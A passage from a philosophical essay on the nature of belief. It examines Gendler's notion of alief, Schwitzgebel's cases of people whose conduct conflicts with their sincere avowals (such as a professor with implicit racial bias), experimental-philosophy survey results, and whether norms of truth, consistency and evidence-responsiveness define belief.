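The visitor might be frightened because she vividly imagines falling, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Gendler answers it with two more of Rozin's experiments. In the first, participants watched sugar go into two bottles, then labelled one "sugar" and the other "sodium cyanide" themselves. They were reluctant to consume sugar from the bottle marked cyanide, but they might have been imagining poison. In the follow-up, published in 1990, the label read "not sodium cyanide, not poison", with a skull and crossbones that also had the word "not" in front of it. Participants were still reluctant to drink Kool-Aid sweetened from that bottle, though somewhat less so. The label invited them to imagine that there was no cyanide, so Gendler concludes that they were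 reacting to the word itself.

This isn't quite decisive, because a reader may have to picture poison briefly to understand "not poison". Gendler replies that a picture the participant has dismissed should not make her hesitate. She adds that a person can know that "not poison" and "safe to consume" cover the same substances and still react differently to the two phrases, whereas someone who keeps the equivalence in mind can't imagine one without imagining the other. She calls this feature of alief hyperopacity, but Thompson reports that she later granted that the idea needs more work before it can distinguish alief from other states. A simpler difference between imagination and alief is that people can imagine more or less what they like, but they can't choose to find the shaped fudge appetising.

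### Do habits ignore evidence?

The argument so far shows that the fear is odd given what the visitor believes. To show that the fear isn't itself a conflicting belief, Gendler needs a general difference between such reactions and beliefs. *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* (Gendler, 2008) describes an alief as an innate or habitual tendency to respond to an apparent stimulus in a particular way. Gendler's main reason for not counting these tendencies as beliefs is that they change with habit rather than changing with the evidence as beliefs do.

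If an engineer shows the frightened visitor his load calculations, she may follow every line and still tremble. If he tells her instead that he has just found a crack, she changes her mind about the floor at once and leaves, although the view through it is the same. The trembling will probably fade if she crosses the walkway every day for a month. Those crossings are also evidence that the floor holds, so the fading alone doesn't show that habit made the difference. But she could get much the same evidence by watching other people cross for a month, and if that left her trembling, habit would be the better explanation for why crossing it herself helped.

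Schwitzgebel thinks the contrast between beliefs that respond to evidence and aliefs that are slow to change is badly overdrawn. When he begins parking in a new lot, the direction he automatically walks from his office changes, sometimes immediately and without further thought. People who learn that "LOL" means "laughing out loud", not "lots of love", also come to react differently to it, some quickly and some slowly. What people say they believe about matters close to their politics or self-image often depends little on evidence, and would be slow to change if the evidence turned against it.

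In *Gendler on alief*, Nagel (2011) cites experiments in which automatic reactions seem to follow the evidence better than considered judgment does. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players start with play money and draw cards one at a time from four decks. Two decks pay well at first but lose money overall because of heavy penalties. The other two pay less but make money overall. Antoine Bechara and his colleagues measured how much players sweated before each choice, and regularly asked them what they knew and felt about the game. Players began to sweat more before drawing from the bad decks, and to favour the good ones, before they reported any difference between the decks. By about the 50th card the average player had a hunch about the decks, and by about the 80th most could explain it.

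Other researchers objected that Bechara's questions were too crude to reveal what players already knew. If so, the players' reactions and judgments may never have conflicted. But these critics agreed that players could use this knowledge without consciously consulting it, so a reaction can be both automatic and well informed.

Nagel also describes how avowals can change without new evidence. In a 1959 experiment, people spent an hour on dull tasks with spools and pegs, then received either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it had been fun. Those who got $1 later rated the tasks more favourably than those who got $20, apparently because $1 was too little to justify what they had said. In a 2004 study of the same effect, low payment changed people's stated attitudes but not their automatic ones.

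Gendler could reply to Nagel that the card players' early reactions were beliefs, since they responded to evidence. But Nagel points out that this would conflict with what Gendler seems to hold elsewhere, that people believe what they would answer on reflection. On Bechara's account, these players would have answered that they saw no difference between the decks. Schwitzgebel agrees with Gendler that a man trembling on a glass walkway still believes it can support him, because the departure from the usual pattern is narrow and has little effect on what the man infers. But he rejects using one principle to exclude all automatic reactions from belief. He seems right, since some of them change as soon as people learn something new. Sensitivity to evidence is still a useful test for a particular reaction, since an observer can give the person the relevant information and see whether the reaction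 changes.

### Whether psychology needs another kind of state

Even if the visitor's fear isn't a belief, it may not need a name of its own. Nagel notes that the three parts of an alief seem to follow one another, with the sight of the drop causing anxiety and the anxiety causing the hesitation. If so, describing the separate steps might explain more than a single word would. Gendler anticipated this objection, arguing that an alief needn't be made of three simpler states just because people need three terms to describe it. An infant's association of its mother with warmth and feeding needn't be made of simpler states either. Belief and desire might instead have developed out of such primitive clusters.

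Several critics would explain each case with whichever familiar mental states fit it, whether perception, desire, imagination or belief. Nagel, for example, suggests that the visitor has an especially stubborn desire to stay alive, which the mere appearance of danger is enough to trigger. This would explain why the reaction seems to need no desire, since a desire that hardly ever varies is easy to overlook. But it replaces only half of Gendler's account. A desire to live gives no reason to back away from a floor one believes to be safe, so something other than that belief must still represent the floor as dangerous.

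Desire's effect on behavior is harder for Gendler to explain in animals. She says that animals have aliefs, as humans do, and Nagel argues that her strict standard for belief may mean that animals have only aliefs. Yet an animal that knows where some food is will go after it when hungry and ignore it when full. Gendler could say that hunger and fullness produce different aliefs, but then she would need a great many aliefs. If she instead allows alief to combine with desire, alief becomes more like belief.

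Thompson argues that psychology already has enough categories. A reaction that conflicts with what someone says might come from an implicit belief, which they aren't actively considering but could report. Or it might come from what the philosopher Stephen Stich called a *subdoxastic state*, which carries information but can't be reported and affects few inferences. The visual system's record of relative depth is an example. Neither category fits the walkway case perfectly. The visitor sincerely denies that the floor is unsafe, even after thinking it over, and her fear is conscious, whereas Stich's states don't have to involve any feeling. Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, mention accounts that keep the category of belief, treat beliefs as stored representations, and explain such mismatches by saying that the mind is fragmented.

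Eric Mandelbaum, another critic, asks what content an alief has. If it is only a chain of associations, such as height, fear and retreat, it makes no claim about the floor, so it can't be false or contradict the visitor's belief that she is safe. If it represents the floor as dangerous, it has the kind of content that beliefs have, and Gendler must explain why it isn't just a belief the visitor disowns. Gendler invites this question by using the word in two ways. She says that, strictly, people alieve a whole cluster of image, feeling and urge, but she also allows the looser remark that visitors "alieve" that the walkway is dangerous.

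Her best answer depends on what the state does. Even if the visitor's alief represents the floor as dangerous, the visitor doesn't infer that the people in the middle are about to die, shout at them to come back or report the walkway to the authorities. An ordinary visitor who believed the floor was about to give way would do all of these things, unless something stopped her. The alief affects very little besides her knees and her grip on the handrail. Thompson would reply that isolation from the rest of a person's thinking comes in degrees, as does sensitivity to evidence. That makes a sharp boundary between alief and belief unlikely, but the frightened visitor's state is still clearly an alief.

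Thompson's broader objection is that once psychologists admit one new state, they will need more. Gendler presents alief as developing earlier than belief, so it should help to explain the minds of very young children. In a standard test, a child watches a puppet put chocolate in a cupboard and leave. Another puppet then moves the chocolate to a basket. Most children under four say that the first puppet will search the basket. But when researchers measure where children look, even infants of about ten months seem to expect others to act on false beliefs. Gendler describes aliefs as insensitive to the possibility that appearances mislead, so they can't explain this ability. Thompson jokingly proposes a further state, "celief", to explain it, then argues that ordinary belief explains it better.

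If Thompson is right about infants, alief is less useful for explaining development than Gendler hoped. But what infants understand about other people has little bearing on why adults tremble on a glass walkway. Thompson's own scheme also includes several kinds of belief as well as subdoxastic states, so it isn't obvious that he needs fewer kinds of mental state than Gendler does. A cautious reader can use "alief" as a name for a recognisable pattern of reactions without deciding whether it is a basic kind of mental state.

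### Flinches and excuses

Used in this modest way, the idea of alief explains why a flinch doesn't disprove what someone says they believe. Ryle counted a shudder among the signs that a skater believes the ice is thin, and it usually is one. But a cue can produce the same shudder in someone who believes the ice is thick. If the reaction appears only with the cue, persists when the person is well informed, and doesn't affect their plans or inferences, it is weak evidence of what they believe.

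People could use alief to explain away anything they do. Schwitzgebel worries that counting only reflective judgments as beliefs encourages a "noxiously comfortable view of ourselves", in which people with the right opinions need not examine their behaviour. The head of department could say that she believes her staff can manage and merely alieves that they can't. That might excuse a pang of anxiety as she switches off her phone, but it is a poor excuse for six years without a full week's leave, or for rewriting letters, which takes time and thought and gives her plenty of chances to stop.

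Gendler argues that alief drives much of what people do from moment to moment, even when it agrees with their beliefs. Part of her evidence comes from priming experiments, including one in which people walked more slowly to a lift after working with words associated with old age. Other laboratories have since had trouble reproducing that result, so it is weak support for such a broad claim.

She also imagines a citizen who believes in redistributing wealth between generations but votes against a "death tax", and suggests that his vote may reflect alief rather than real opposition to redistribution. Voting is deliberate, so this explanation needs more support here than it does when someone trembles on a walkway. One could ask him about the same measure under the name "inheritance tax", making sure he understands that only the name has changed. If he now supports it, the phrase "death tax"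 probably drove his vote. If he opposes it under every name, and also opposes other ways to redistribute the same wealth, alief no longer explains his vote.

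## What to say when sincere words and conduct disagree

Some people's conduct conflicts with their sincere words much more widely than that of the frightened visitor on the glass walkway, and philosophers disagree about what these people believe. Schwitzgebel describes three such people.

### Juliet, Kaipeng and Ben

Juliet is a white American philosophy professor. She has critically reviewed the research on race and intelligence, concluded that the races are equally intelligent, and defended that conclusion many times. Yet when she looks over a new class, the black students never seem bright to her. She is more surprised when one of them makes an insightful comment than when a white or Asian student does, and her bias affects her grading. On a hiring committee, she needs more evidence to think a black applicant is intelligent than to think a white applicant is. She may know all this about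 herself. Sometimes she tries to read black students' comments generously, but the effort can turn into condescension.

Stoic arguments have convinced Kaipeng that death is not bad. He can recite them, and he accepts every step. But he trembles on the battlefield, and not only because he fears pain. When a good person dies, he is sorry, and not only for the friends left behind. He also takes care to stay alive for reasons beyond duty.

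Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He realises at once that he will have to drive another way. But on each of the next two days he heads for it anyway and remembers the email only when he sees the bridge. He also forgets to allow extra time for the journey, and he persuades his spouse to collect the dry cleaning although the new route goes right past the cleaner's.

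Ben will turn round if a passenger reminds him that the bridge is closed, and he has no stake in its being open. Juliet can remind herself of the research whenever she likes, but the next class still looks the same to her. She also departs from her stated view in her conscious opinions about particular people, such as that this applicant isn't very able. Kaipeng departs from his mostly in feelings and precautions, and he may have an excuse that Juliet lacks. Perhaps people can't help wanting to live, whatever they think of death, whereas no ordinary desire would explain why an essay looks weaker when its author is black. Kaipeng's proposition is also about value, so nothing could show him that he is wrong as plainly as the closed bridge shows Ben.

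### Siding with her judgment or with her conduct

Philosophers' treatments of similar cases suggest five answers to whether Juliet believes that the races are equally intelligent: she believes it, she believes the opposite, she switches between the two, she believes both, or she is somewhere in between. Only Schwitzgebel was writing about Juliet herself, so the other verdicts extend what philosophers said about similar cases, largely as he reports it. Two of the five views give most weight to only some of the things she tends to do.

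| What Juliet tends to do | Fits | Who gives it most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Concludes from the research that the races are equally intelligent | Equality | Zimmerman and Gendler |
| Defends equality in argument | Equality | Zimmerman and Gendler |
| Reacts with shock to openly racist remarks | Equality | Nobody in particular: it is spontaneous, but it agrees with what she says |
| Finds that the black students in a new class don't look bright | Inequality | Hunter |
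| Feels more surprise at good work by a black student | Inequality | Hunter |
| Needs more evidence that a black applicant is intelligent | Inequality | Hunter |

The other three verdicts use every row. Darrell Rowbottom counts each row only while Juliet is showing it. Brie Gertler, as Schwitzgebel reads her, treats Juliet's readiness to affirm equality as enough for one belief and her contrary pattern of reactions as enough for another. Schwitzgebel himself weighs all the rows together and finds that they don't amount to either belief.

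Aaron Zimmerman and Gendler hold that belief belongs to a person's thoughtful side, and that Juliet's other reactions come from habit, association or alief. Zimmerman supports this by pointing to how people treat someone who slips up. In his example, which resembles Ben's case, a man absent-mindedly takes his rubbish to where the bin used to be. Nobody would call him ignorant or try to argue him out of thinking the bin is still there. Arguing with Juliet seems equally pointless, since she could probably make the case for equality better than her critics.

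Schwitzgebel answers that people's reactions support both sides. Ben can fairly blame himself for assuming that the bridge was open. A colleague might even make some progress by arguing for equality with Juliet at the right moment. Her reading of the research deserves praise, but few people would praise her for deep egalitarian convictions.

The hiring committee case is harder for Zimmerman and Gendler. Juliet may sit with the files, think carefully and conclude that the black applicant is the weaker one. That is a sincere, considered judgment, so on their view she believes it. One such judgment is compatible with equality, since somebody has to be the weakest applicant. But someone whose belief in equality guided her judgments would be puzzled if she kept reaching the same conclusion, and would doubt her own assessments. If Juliet's general judgment doesn't affect her particular ones even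 when she is thinking hard, it is odd to say that the general judgment determines what she believes.

David Hunter reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks people can have *alienated* beliefs, which they themselves judge to be false or unjustified, just as a smoker can want a cigarette and wish that he didn't. He defines believing a proposition as being disposed to act and react in ways that would advance one's plans if it were true. Schwitzgebel sees the appeal of this view. If he had to choose, he would say that Juliet has the racist belief, because her students and colleagues mainly want to know how she will treat them.

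Hardly anyone would say, "I believe that death is bad, but that belief is false." Hunter could reply that a remark may be odd and still be true. His definition of belief as a disposition to treat the world as if a claim were true raises a more serious difficulty. Someone who judges a claim false argues against it and won't rely on it when she reasons carefully, so she lacks part of that disposition, and repudiating the belief therefore weakens it. Schwitzgebel concludes that alienated beliefs are always in-between cases, and Hunter allows that an in-between verdict may sometimes be right.

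### Two beliefs, by turns or together

Rowbottom suggests that such a person's credence is very sensitive to context. Ben is confident that the bridge is closed when he reads the email, and much less so when driving towards it. Kaipeng is sure in his office that death is not bad, then loses confidence on the battlefield. The idea fits Ben best. Schwitzgebel is willing to say that Ben fully believes the bridge is closed at the moment he reads about it, and returns to a mixed state afterwards.

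It works less well for Juliet. Schwitzgebel asks what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. Beliefs persist when we aren't thinking about them, so she must have some attitude to racial equality even then. Rowbottom could say that her overall attitude is this sensitivity to context. But that doesn't help when she shows both sides at once, as she might when marking a black student's essay on the equality of the races, agreeing with its conclusion while giving it too low a grade.

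The essay is compatible with the view, which Schwitzgebel finds in Gertler, that Juliet believes both that the races are equally intelligent and that they are not. Contradictory beliefs would also explain why her condition seems irrational and not just untidy. But someone who hears only that Juliet believes both things cannot predict what she will do. The speaker has to add that she argues like an egalitarian but doesn't grade like one. Schwitzgebel thinks that once listeners know this, they learn nothing more from being told that she has two contradictory beliefs.

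Defenders of contradictory belief might give their claim more substance by saying that Juliet's mind stores two conflicting representations in separate systems. Schwitzgebel grants that this is possible. But representationalists generally count a stored representation as a belief only if it is integrated with much of the rest of a person's thinking, and each of Juliet's representations would guide only part of her thinking.

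Fred Sommers instead divides belief into taking the world to be a certain way, as an animal without language might, and taking a proposition to be true. On his account a person can do both, and Juliet would believe in inequality in the first way and in equality in the second. This oversimplifies her case, since her shock at racist remarks is as visceral as her bias.

### In between

Schwitzgebel thinks "believes" is a vague word, like "tall". A man who is five foot eleven isn't clearly tall or clearly not tall, so a careful speaker would just give his height. Schwitzgebel also compares Juliet to his computer, which works well except after a print job. He could tell his son, who wants to play games on a plane, that the computer is stable, and tell a friend who wants to print her dissertation that it isn't.

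A short answer about Juliet can be fair in the same way. If someone only wants to know which side she will take in a debate, "she believes in equality" is enough. A black student warning another off her class could fairly say that she doesn't think black people are as smart as white people. Without such a purpose, a careful speaker has to describe the pattern. Juliet will defend equality against anyone and condemn open racism, but she will underrate most black people when she first meets them, mark their work down unless she is on her guard, and be too slow to recognise their ability. This description tells her students and colleagues far more than a yes or a no. Her commitment to equality shapes some of what she feels and does as well as what she says, so she has more than an assent-inclined state, but she falls well short of strict belief.

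The in-between verdict doesn't depend on the dispositional account of belief. A functionalist can say that Juliet's state plays part of the causal role of a belief, and an interpretationist can say that neither attribution fits her very well.

A single credence can't replace the description. Suppose Juliet argues like someone with a credence of 0.95 in equality but treats her students like someone with a credence of 0.35. The average, 0.65, could also describe a colleague who is mildly inclined towards equality in both the seminar room and the classroom. He would hedge in debates where she is certain, and he would probably judge new students more fairly than she does. A separate number for each setting would be better, but would still leave out her shock, her attempts to correct herself, and the essay that she agrees with and undermarks. Schwitzgebel argues that people can depart from a belief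 in many respects at once, while a credence can only go up or down.

A representationalist may object that this describes Juliet without explaining why she behaves as she does. Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, replies that representationalists assume too much about how the mind is built and have trouble specifying which representations cause the behaviour. Juliet's surprise at a good essay, for instance, might come from a stored generalisation about race, an opinion about this student, or many small associations. We can describe her accurately without knowing which, but anyone who wants to change her needs to know, because argument might dislodge a generalisation and have little effect on associations.

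Philosophers disagree about whether biases like hers are beliefs. Spaulding (2021), in *Beliefs and biases*, reports that they disagree about evidence, about how stable the biases are, and about how consistently the biases guide action. Jenson (2015), in *The Belief Illusion*, treats the notions of alief, contradictory belief and in-between belief as attempts to save the category of belief for cognitive science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among the philosophers who deny that beliefs exist.

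The psychology behind these disputes needs to be treated with caution. In *Implicit Attitudes, Science, and Philosophy*, Machery presents philosophers' fascination with it as a lesson in how to treat science whose conclusions are morally and politically appealing. If the psychology is unreliable, we may be wrong about how many people are like Juliet, but this doesn't change what we should say about her, because Schwitzgebel stipulates how she behaves.

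### How ordinary people describe Juliet and Ben

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, tested versions of the Juliet and Ben stories in the same study as Kate's history exam. Passers-by at the University of Wisconsin at Madison each read one story and answered one yes-or-no question, about either what the character knows or what the character believes. Thirty people answered each version.

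The Juliet in this study is prejudiced against student athletes. When two soccer players visit her office, she explains the basics slowly and doesn't notice that their questions are intelligent. But she openly affirms that athletes are as capable as other students. A study by her department head supports this claim, and her own records show that her athletes have done slightly better than her other students.

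| Character and proposition | "Knows" | "Believes" |
|---|---|---|
| Juliet: her athletes are as capable as her other students | 63% | 23% |
| Ben: the bridge is closed | 67% | 50% |
| Jamie, just after a film about aliens hatching in taps: only water will come out of the tap | 83% | 30% |
| Tim, who explains away every sign of his wife's affair: she is cheating on him | 87% | 67% |

Only seven of 30 people said that Juliet believes what she openly affirms. If ordinary speakers judged belief by sincere words alone, most should have said that she does. Half said that Ben believes the bridge is closed, so they may also have seen a difference between forgetting a fact and living at odds with it. The proposal that people use "believe" in a thick sense doesn't obviously explain why so few said Juliet believes either, since her avowals should count towards belief in that sense.

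The numbers are small, though, and the gap between knowing and believing was not statistically significant for Ben or Tim. Juliet's story also has a whole paragraph on her prejudice before it mentions her opinions, which may have influenced the answers. And nobody could answer "in between", so the 23 people who said no might have thought that Juliet believes the opposite, that she has no settled view, or that she half believes it.

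Ben's figures are relevant to an objection to the in-between verdict. His spouse might well ask why he hasn't allowed more time, since he knows that the bridge is closed. If knowledge requires belief, as most philosophers think, Ben must believe it too. Schwitzgebel accepts that Ben knows but denies that he fully believes. He relies on Ryle's contrast between knowledge as a capacity and belief as a tendency. Ben is able to get the route right but doesn't have much tendency to do so. Across all five stories, 77 per cent of answers credited the character with knowledge and 41 per cent with belief. After four further studies, Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2012) concluded in *God Knows (But does God Believe?)* that philosophers shouldn't treat the claim that knowledge requires belief as the default view.

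People seem to give words much more weight when the speaker has a delusion. A patient with Capgras delusion says that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the patient may still live with the "impostor" and do little to find the missing person. Some philosophers therefore doubt that delusions are beliefs. But *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions* (Rose, Buckwalter and Turri, 2014) reports five studies of such delusions, which found that ordinary people regard them as perfectly typical beliefs.

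The difference may depend on whether something other than belief could explain the words. A man has little apparent reason to keep saying that his wife is an impostor unless he believes it, whereas a professor has plenty of social reasons to say that her students are equally capable. Researchers could test this by changing Juliet's story so that all her colleagues disapprove of her egalitarian opinions. If many more people then said that she believes what she says, suspicion of her motives would explain much of the low figure.

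### Which use of the word serves people better

People don't use the word "belief" consistently, so philosophers have some room to decide what they want it to mean. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2017) uses *intellectualism* for the view that sincerely endorsing a proposition is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. He rejects this view on practical grounds.

His main example is Daniel, a left-leaning graduate student who says passionately that low-wage workers deserve as much respect as the well paid. Daniel tips generously, but he defers to doctors and lawyers without thinking about it. When he corners a busser in a diner to tell him that clearing tables is just as valuable as writing philosophy, it sounds false to them both. Daniel would probably not notice anything wrong if a well-dressed man interrupted a shop assistant who was serving a shabby customer,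 but if their roles were reversed, he would think the interruption rude.

Schwitzgebel argues that because philosophers use "belief" to explain action and define knowledge, they should keep the word for the most important thing it could reasonably name. He thinks that thing is how people generally act, reason and feel, and that "judgment" is an adequate word for what Daniel sincerely endorses. If we called Daniel a believer outright, we would be telling him that he already has the attitude that matters most. If what he believes also depends on how he treats people, he has to look at how he treats them before he can say what he believes.

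Gendler, Zimmerman and Karen Jones worry that this is too harsh. Daniel might become defensive, and might respond better to hearing that of course he believes in equal respect but has some reactions that don't fit. Schwitzgebel replies that the evidence on confronting prejudice is mixed, and that Daniel may find "in between" easier to hear than a flat denial. He also doubts that many people could see themselves in a charge of contradictory belief. *Believing in Monsters*, in Nautilus, applies the point to dehumanisation. Readers who oppose racism can hardly imagine fully believing that some race is subhuman, but they may be able to admit that they could have such a representation and sometimes act on it.

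This is a reasonable case, but it relies on guesses about how people would respond to a change in terminology. Schwitzgebel doesn't object in principle to keeping "belief" for what people endorse while urging them to watch their aliefs, but he expects this to be less effective.

Intellectualists can also reply that a sincere judgment has a special authority. The philosopher Saul Kripke proposed the principle that a normal speaker who sincerely assents to a sentence on reflection believes the claim it expresses. Matthew Boyle holds that a rational person's belief consists in her continuing assent. When someone asks Juliet whether the races are equally intelligent, she considers the research and makes up her mind, rather than searching her own behaviour for clues. She can defend her answer or take it back, which she can't do with a feeling of surprise, and other people can hold her to it.

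Some reactions to inconsistency support the intellectualist. If Sally seems to believe her marble is in the basket but then looks for it in the box, observers will conclude they were wrong about what she believed. *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* suggests that a conspiracy theorist's peers would react differently if he acted against his theory. Juliet's friends, too, might tell her she isn't living up to her beliefs, which assumes she has them.

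Careful reflection is sometimes a worse guide than a quick answer. Marley-Payne's *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* cites an experiment in which basketball experts who had to analyse their reasons before predicting the result of a game were less accurate than those who simply answered. In another experiment, people who gave reasons before predicting how long their relationships would last did worse than people who didn't. Intellectualists would also have to decide what to say when someone's quick, sincere answer differs from the one they reach after thinking it over.

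Schwitzgebel accepts that we talk about belief both to report what a person would say and to predict and explain what they do. People's words and actions usually match, as when a professor says that class starts at two and turns up at two, but Daniel's conflict. If a friend asks whether he believes that the working poor deserve equal respect, "it's complicated" would give the wrong idea, so the friend expects a plain yes. But his grandmother can also tell him, with some justice, that he doesn't really believe it.

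Wang Yangming, an early sixteenth-century neo-Confucian philosopher, would have agreed with the grandmother. He held that people who neglect their parents don't really know how to treat them, whatever they say. Schwitzgebel isn't sure he would go that far. He suggests giving sincere statements of belief half or a quarter of the credit, especially when people feel guilty about not living up to them.

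Juliet's judgment settles which side she is on, what reasons she will give and what others may fairly demand of her, but not how the next essay will look to her, which a student deciding whether to take her class needs to know.

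## Norms as a test: truth, evidence and consistency

Juliet's judgment can be mistaken, so other people can challenge it. They can show her a study she overlooked, or point out that she denies something that follows from her view. Nobody can correct a craving or a daydream in this way. Many philosophers conclude that a state is a belief only if certain standards, or *norms*, apply to it, even if it falls short of them.

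Suppose a manager is overseeing the refit of a public library that is due to reopen on 1 September. In April she tells everyone that the project will finish on time. She may believe this, or she may only accept it for planning, because the builders, the removal firm and the printers all need to work to the same date. Either way, she would say the same thing and draw up the same schedule.

### Mistaken if the library opens late

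Bernard Williams wrote in 1970 that beliefs aim at truth. Nishi Shah and David Velleman, Ralph Wedgwood, and Engel have since defended versions of the idea that a belief is correct if it is true and incorrect if it is false, however good the evidence for it was. If a water main bursts in August and floods the basement, the manager's belief in the 1 September date was reasonable but incorrect.

So one can ask the manager in April whether a late opening would show that she is wrong now. She should say yes if she believes the date, but she can say no if she has only accepted it, because she chose it to coordinate three firms. A planning date has to be useful, and it can be useful even if everyone expects to miss it, for instance because builders work faster to a tight deadline.

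This question doesn't separate belief from every other attitude. A guess at the number of sweets in a jar is also wrong if it is false, but guessing isn't believing. The head of department says her staff can manage without her, and would readily agree that she is mistaken if they can't, but she doesn't act as if they can.

### Accepting what follows

Nick Zangwill holds that part of what makes a state a belief is which other attitudes it rationally requires. Suppose the library has rented a temporary reading room until 31 August and won't need it in September if it reopens on the 1st. A manager who believes it will reopen then, and sees this connection, ought to believe that she can let the lease end, or else reconsider the date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar disposition in believers, a readiness to agree to a further claim once someone shows that it follows.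 Zangwill's view goes further, because it implies that a believer who refuses to agree is making a mistake and not just behaving unusually.

A manager who only accepts the date can draw the same conclusion about the lease as one who believes it. Helton (2020), in *If You Can’t Change What You Believe, You Don’t Believe It*, makes this point with a geometry student who tries to prove that no triangle has four sides by supposing that one does and looking for a contradiction. She can draw the same conclusions from this supposition as she could if she believed it, but she only supposes those conclusions. Helton doubts that this difference helps much in hard cases, since we may not be able to tell whether someone believes a conclusion until we know whether she believes the premise.

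We have more evidence about the manager, because she also reasons about things outside the project. Suppose a friend wants to hold his book launch at the library in mid-September. She will tell him to go ahead if she believes in the date, but will probably advise him to find somewhere else if she only accepts it.

Someone may also fail to draw a conclusion because she hasn't noticed it. How easily this happens may depend on how the mind stores beliefs. If it stores them as something like a map, moving a mountain on the map changes its distance from everything else at once. If it stores them as something like sentences, the person has to infer each new distance separately and can easily miss one. An observer should therefore point out the connection before treating the manager's silence as evidence.

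If one claim implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first, so anyone confident enough to believe the first has no reason to withhold belief from the second. But a conclusion that depends on several beliefs together can be less probable than any of them, so the norm also needs a limit. Suppose the refit has ten stages, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of finishing on time, and any late stage delays the opening. The chance that none is late is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The manager could reasonably believe of each stage that it will finish on time without believing that the library will open on time.

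### Being able to change one's mind

In May, the window supplier writes that the frames will arrive five weeks late, and the plasterers can't start without them. If the manager believed the library would open on the planned date, she should now be less confident, however much she wants it to open. If she had only accepted the date, she can keep it until everyone agrees on a new one, even if she thinks a delay is likely. She could also drop it without any evidence of a delay, if the council decided to hold the opening in October.

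People don't always respond to evidence as they should. The manager might insist that the supplier always exaggerates, and stop reading his emails. She could still believe the date, because breaking a norm is different from not being subject to it. A motorist who does 50 in a 30 zone breaks the speed limit, but a train running beside the road doesn't, because the limit doesn't apply to trains. The stubborn manager is like the motorist. Her excuses and unread emails suggest that the news conflicts with something she thinks is true, whereas a manager who had only accepted the date could read the emails calmly and leave the schedule alone.

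Some philosophers may think that people can break so many norms that they have no beliefs at all. Tumulty mentions an interpretation of Davidson on which seriously irrational people have no attitudes with any content. Helton's requirement is much weaker, and it leaves room for a great deal of irrationality. A believer must be *able* to revise her belief in response to strong evidence against it, even if she seldom does. Helton argues for this from two premises:

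- Someone who believes a proposition and has strong enough evidence against it, which nothing else she knows undermines, has a rational obligation to revise the belief. Other obligations may outweigh this one.
- People have such an obligation only if they can fulfil it with the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have.

If both premises are true, anyone who has a belief and strong evidence against it must be able to revise it. Helton supports the second premise by pointing out that someone who can't read Mandarin isn't irrational for keeping a belief that a Mandarin text contradicts. The ability to revise a belief need not be voluntary, just as people can recognise a loved one's voice or fall asleep, but not at will.

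Feelings don't remove the obligation to change one's mind. In another of Helton's examples, a juror dislikes the defendant so much that he dwells on the incriminating evidence and can't stop thinking the man is guilty while he feels this way. Helton thinks he still ought to change his mind, because what stops him is a mental state rather than the lack of a mechanism for doing so. The same would be true of a manager whose pride in her project kept her from accepting that it was late.

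The requirement has one very odd result. Sheryl has good evidence that the farmers' market is on Fridays. Then a small brain lesion leaves her unable to revise this one view. Her friends tell her that the market has moved to Sundays, and she comes across it one Sunday, but she still turns up every Friday to shop. Helton concludes that Sheryl doesn't believe that the market is on Fridays, although she sincerely says so, acts on it and reasons from it.

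Helton responds that people can do all this without believing. In the novel *Uncle Vampire*, a teenager, Carolyn, talks, acts and reasons as if her uncle were a vampire. She later tells a therapist that he molests her. Helton thinks the vampire story is probably a pretence that pervades Carolyn's life and helps her cope with what she does believe.

Sheryl's case is different because she has no conflicting belief that her view of the market could be covering up. Unlike someone who was merely pretending, she doesn't expect to find a market on a Sunday. It is hard to say what her state lacks that a strict belief has, apart from the ability to change. One could just as well say that Sheryl has a belief and a good excuse for not revising it.

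In *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, Flores defends a similar requirement without Helton's first premise, because she thinks some believers have no rational obligations. Bees, for example, seem to update their mental maps when another bee's dance indicates where pollen is. Flores thinks they plausibly have beliefs, though nobody would blame them for their mistakes. Caterpillars, by contrast, find food by climbing towards the light, and if someone puts a lamp at the foot of the tree, they climb down and starve.

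Flores's own argument starts from what people use the concept of belief for. They need to know when they can change someone's mind with evidence, rather than by bullying or distracting them. If we said that someone had a belief although evidence could change it only by a freak accident, we would mislead others about whether it was worth reasoning with that person. But evidence often fails to change ordinary beliefs, so we can't promise that it will always work. She concludes that a believer needs a *capacity* to respond rationally to evidence.

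Tiredness, fear or attachment to an idea can *mask* a person's capacity to respond to evidence, just as injury or exhaustion can stop a runner who is able to cover ten kilometres in under 40 minutes from doing so. One way to test for the capacity is to remove whatever is interfering and see whether evidence then makes a difference. Someone who imagines a tropical holiday while grading at home has excellent evidence that she isn't on a beach. That evidence keeps her beliefs accurate, but it doesn't stop the daydream. To test the manager, a colleague could go through the delivery dates with her at a quiet moment when nobody was judging her. If she then became less sure of 1 September, she probably believed in that date all along.

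A claim that something is masking the capacity needs its own evidence, just as an excuse for conduct does. For example, if fear for her reputation stops the manager from facing the delay, she should easily see that the same delay would ruin another manager's schedule.

### The man who says that his wife is an impostor

These tests are harder to apply to a man with Capgras delusion. He says an impostor has replaced his wife, and he keeps saying so even though the woman looks exactly like his wife and remembers their life together. Yet he doesn't go looking for his wife. In *Clinical delusions*, Bortolotti (2010) describes delusions as a symptom of several disorders, including schizophrenia and dementia. According to Wilkinson (2014), the dispute over whether delusions are beliefs is about both what is going on in the patient and which norms he breaks.

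*Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness* (Flores, 2021) describes the leading explanation of the Capgras delusion. Patients recognise faces normally but usually lack the emotional response they once had to people they love, which researchers can measure through the electrical conductance of the skin. The husband therefore feels that something is wrong each time he looks at his wife, and this seems to him like fresh evidence that she is someone else.

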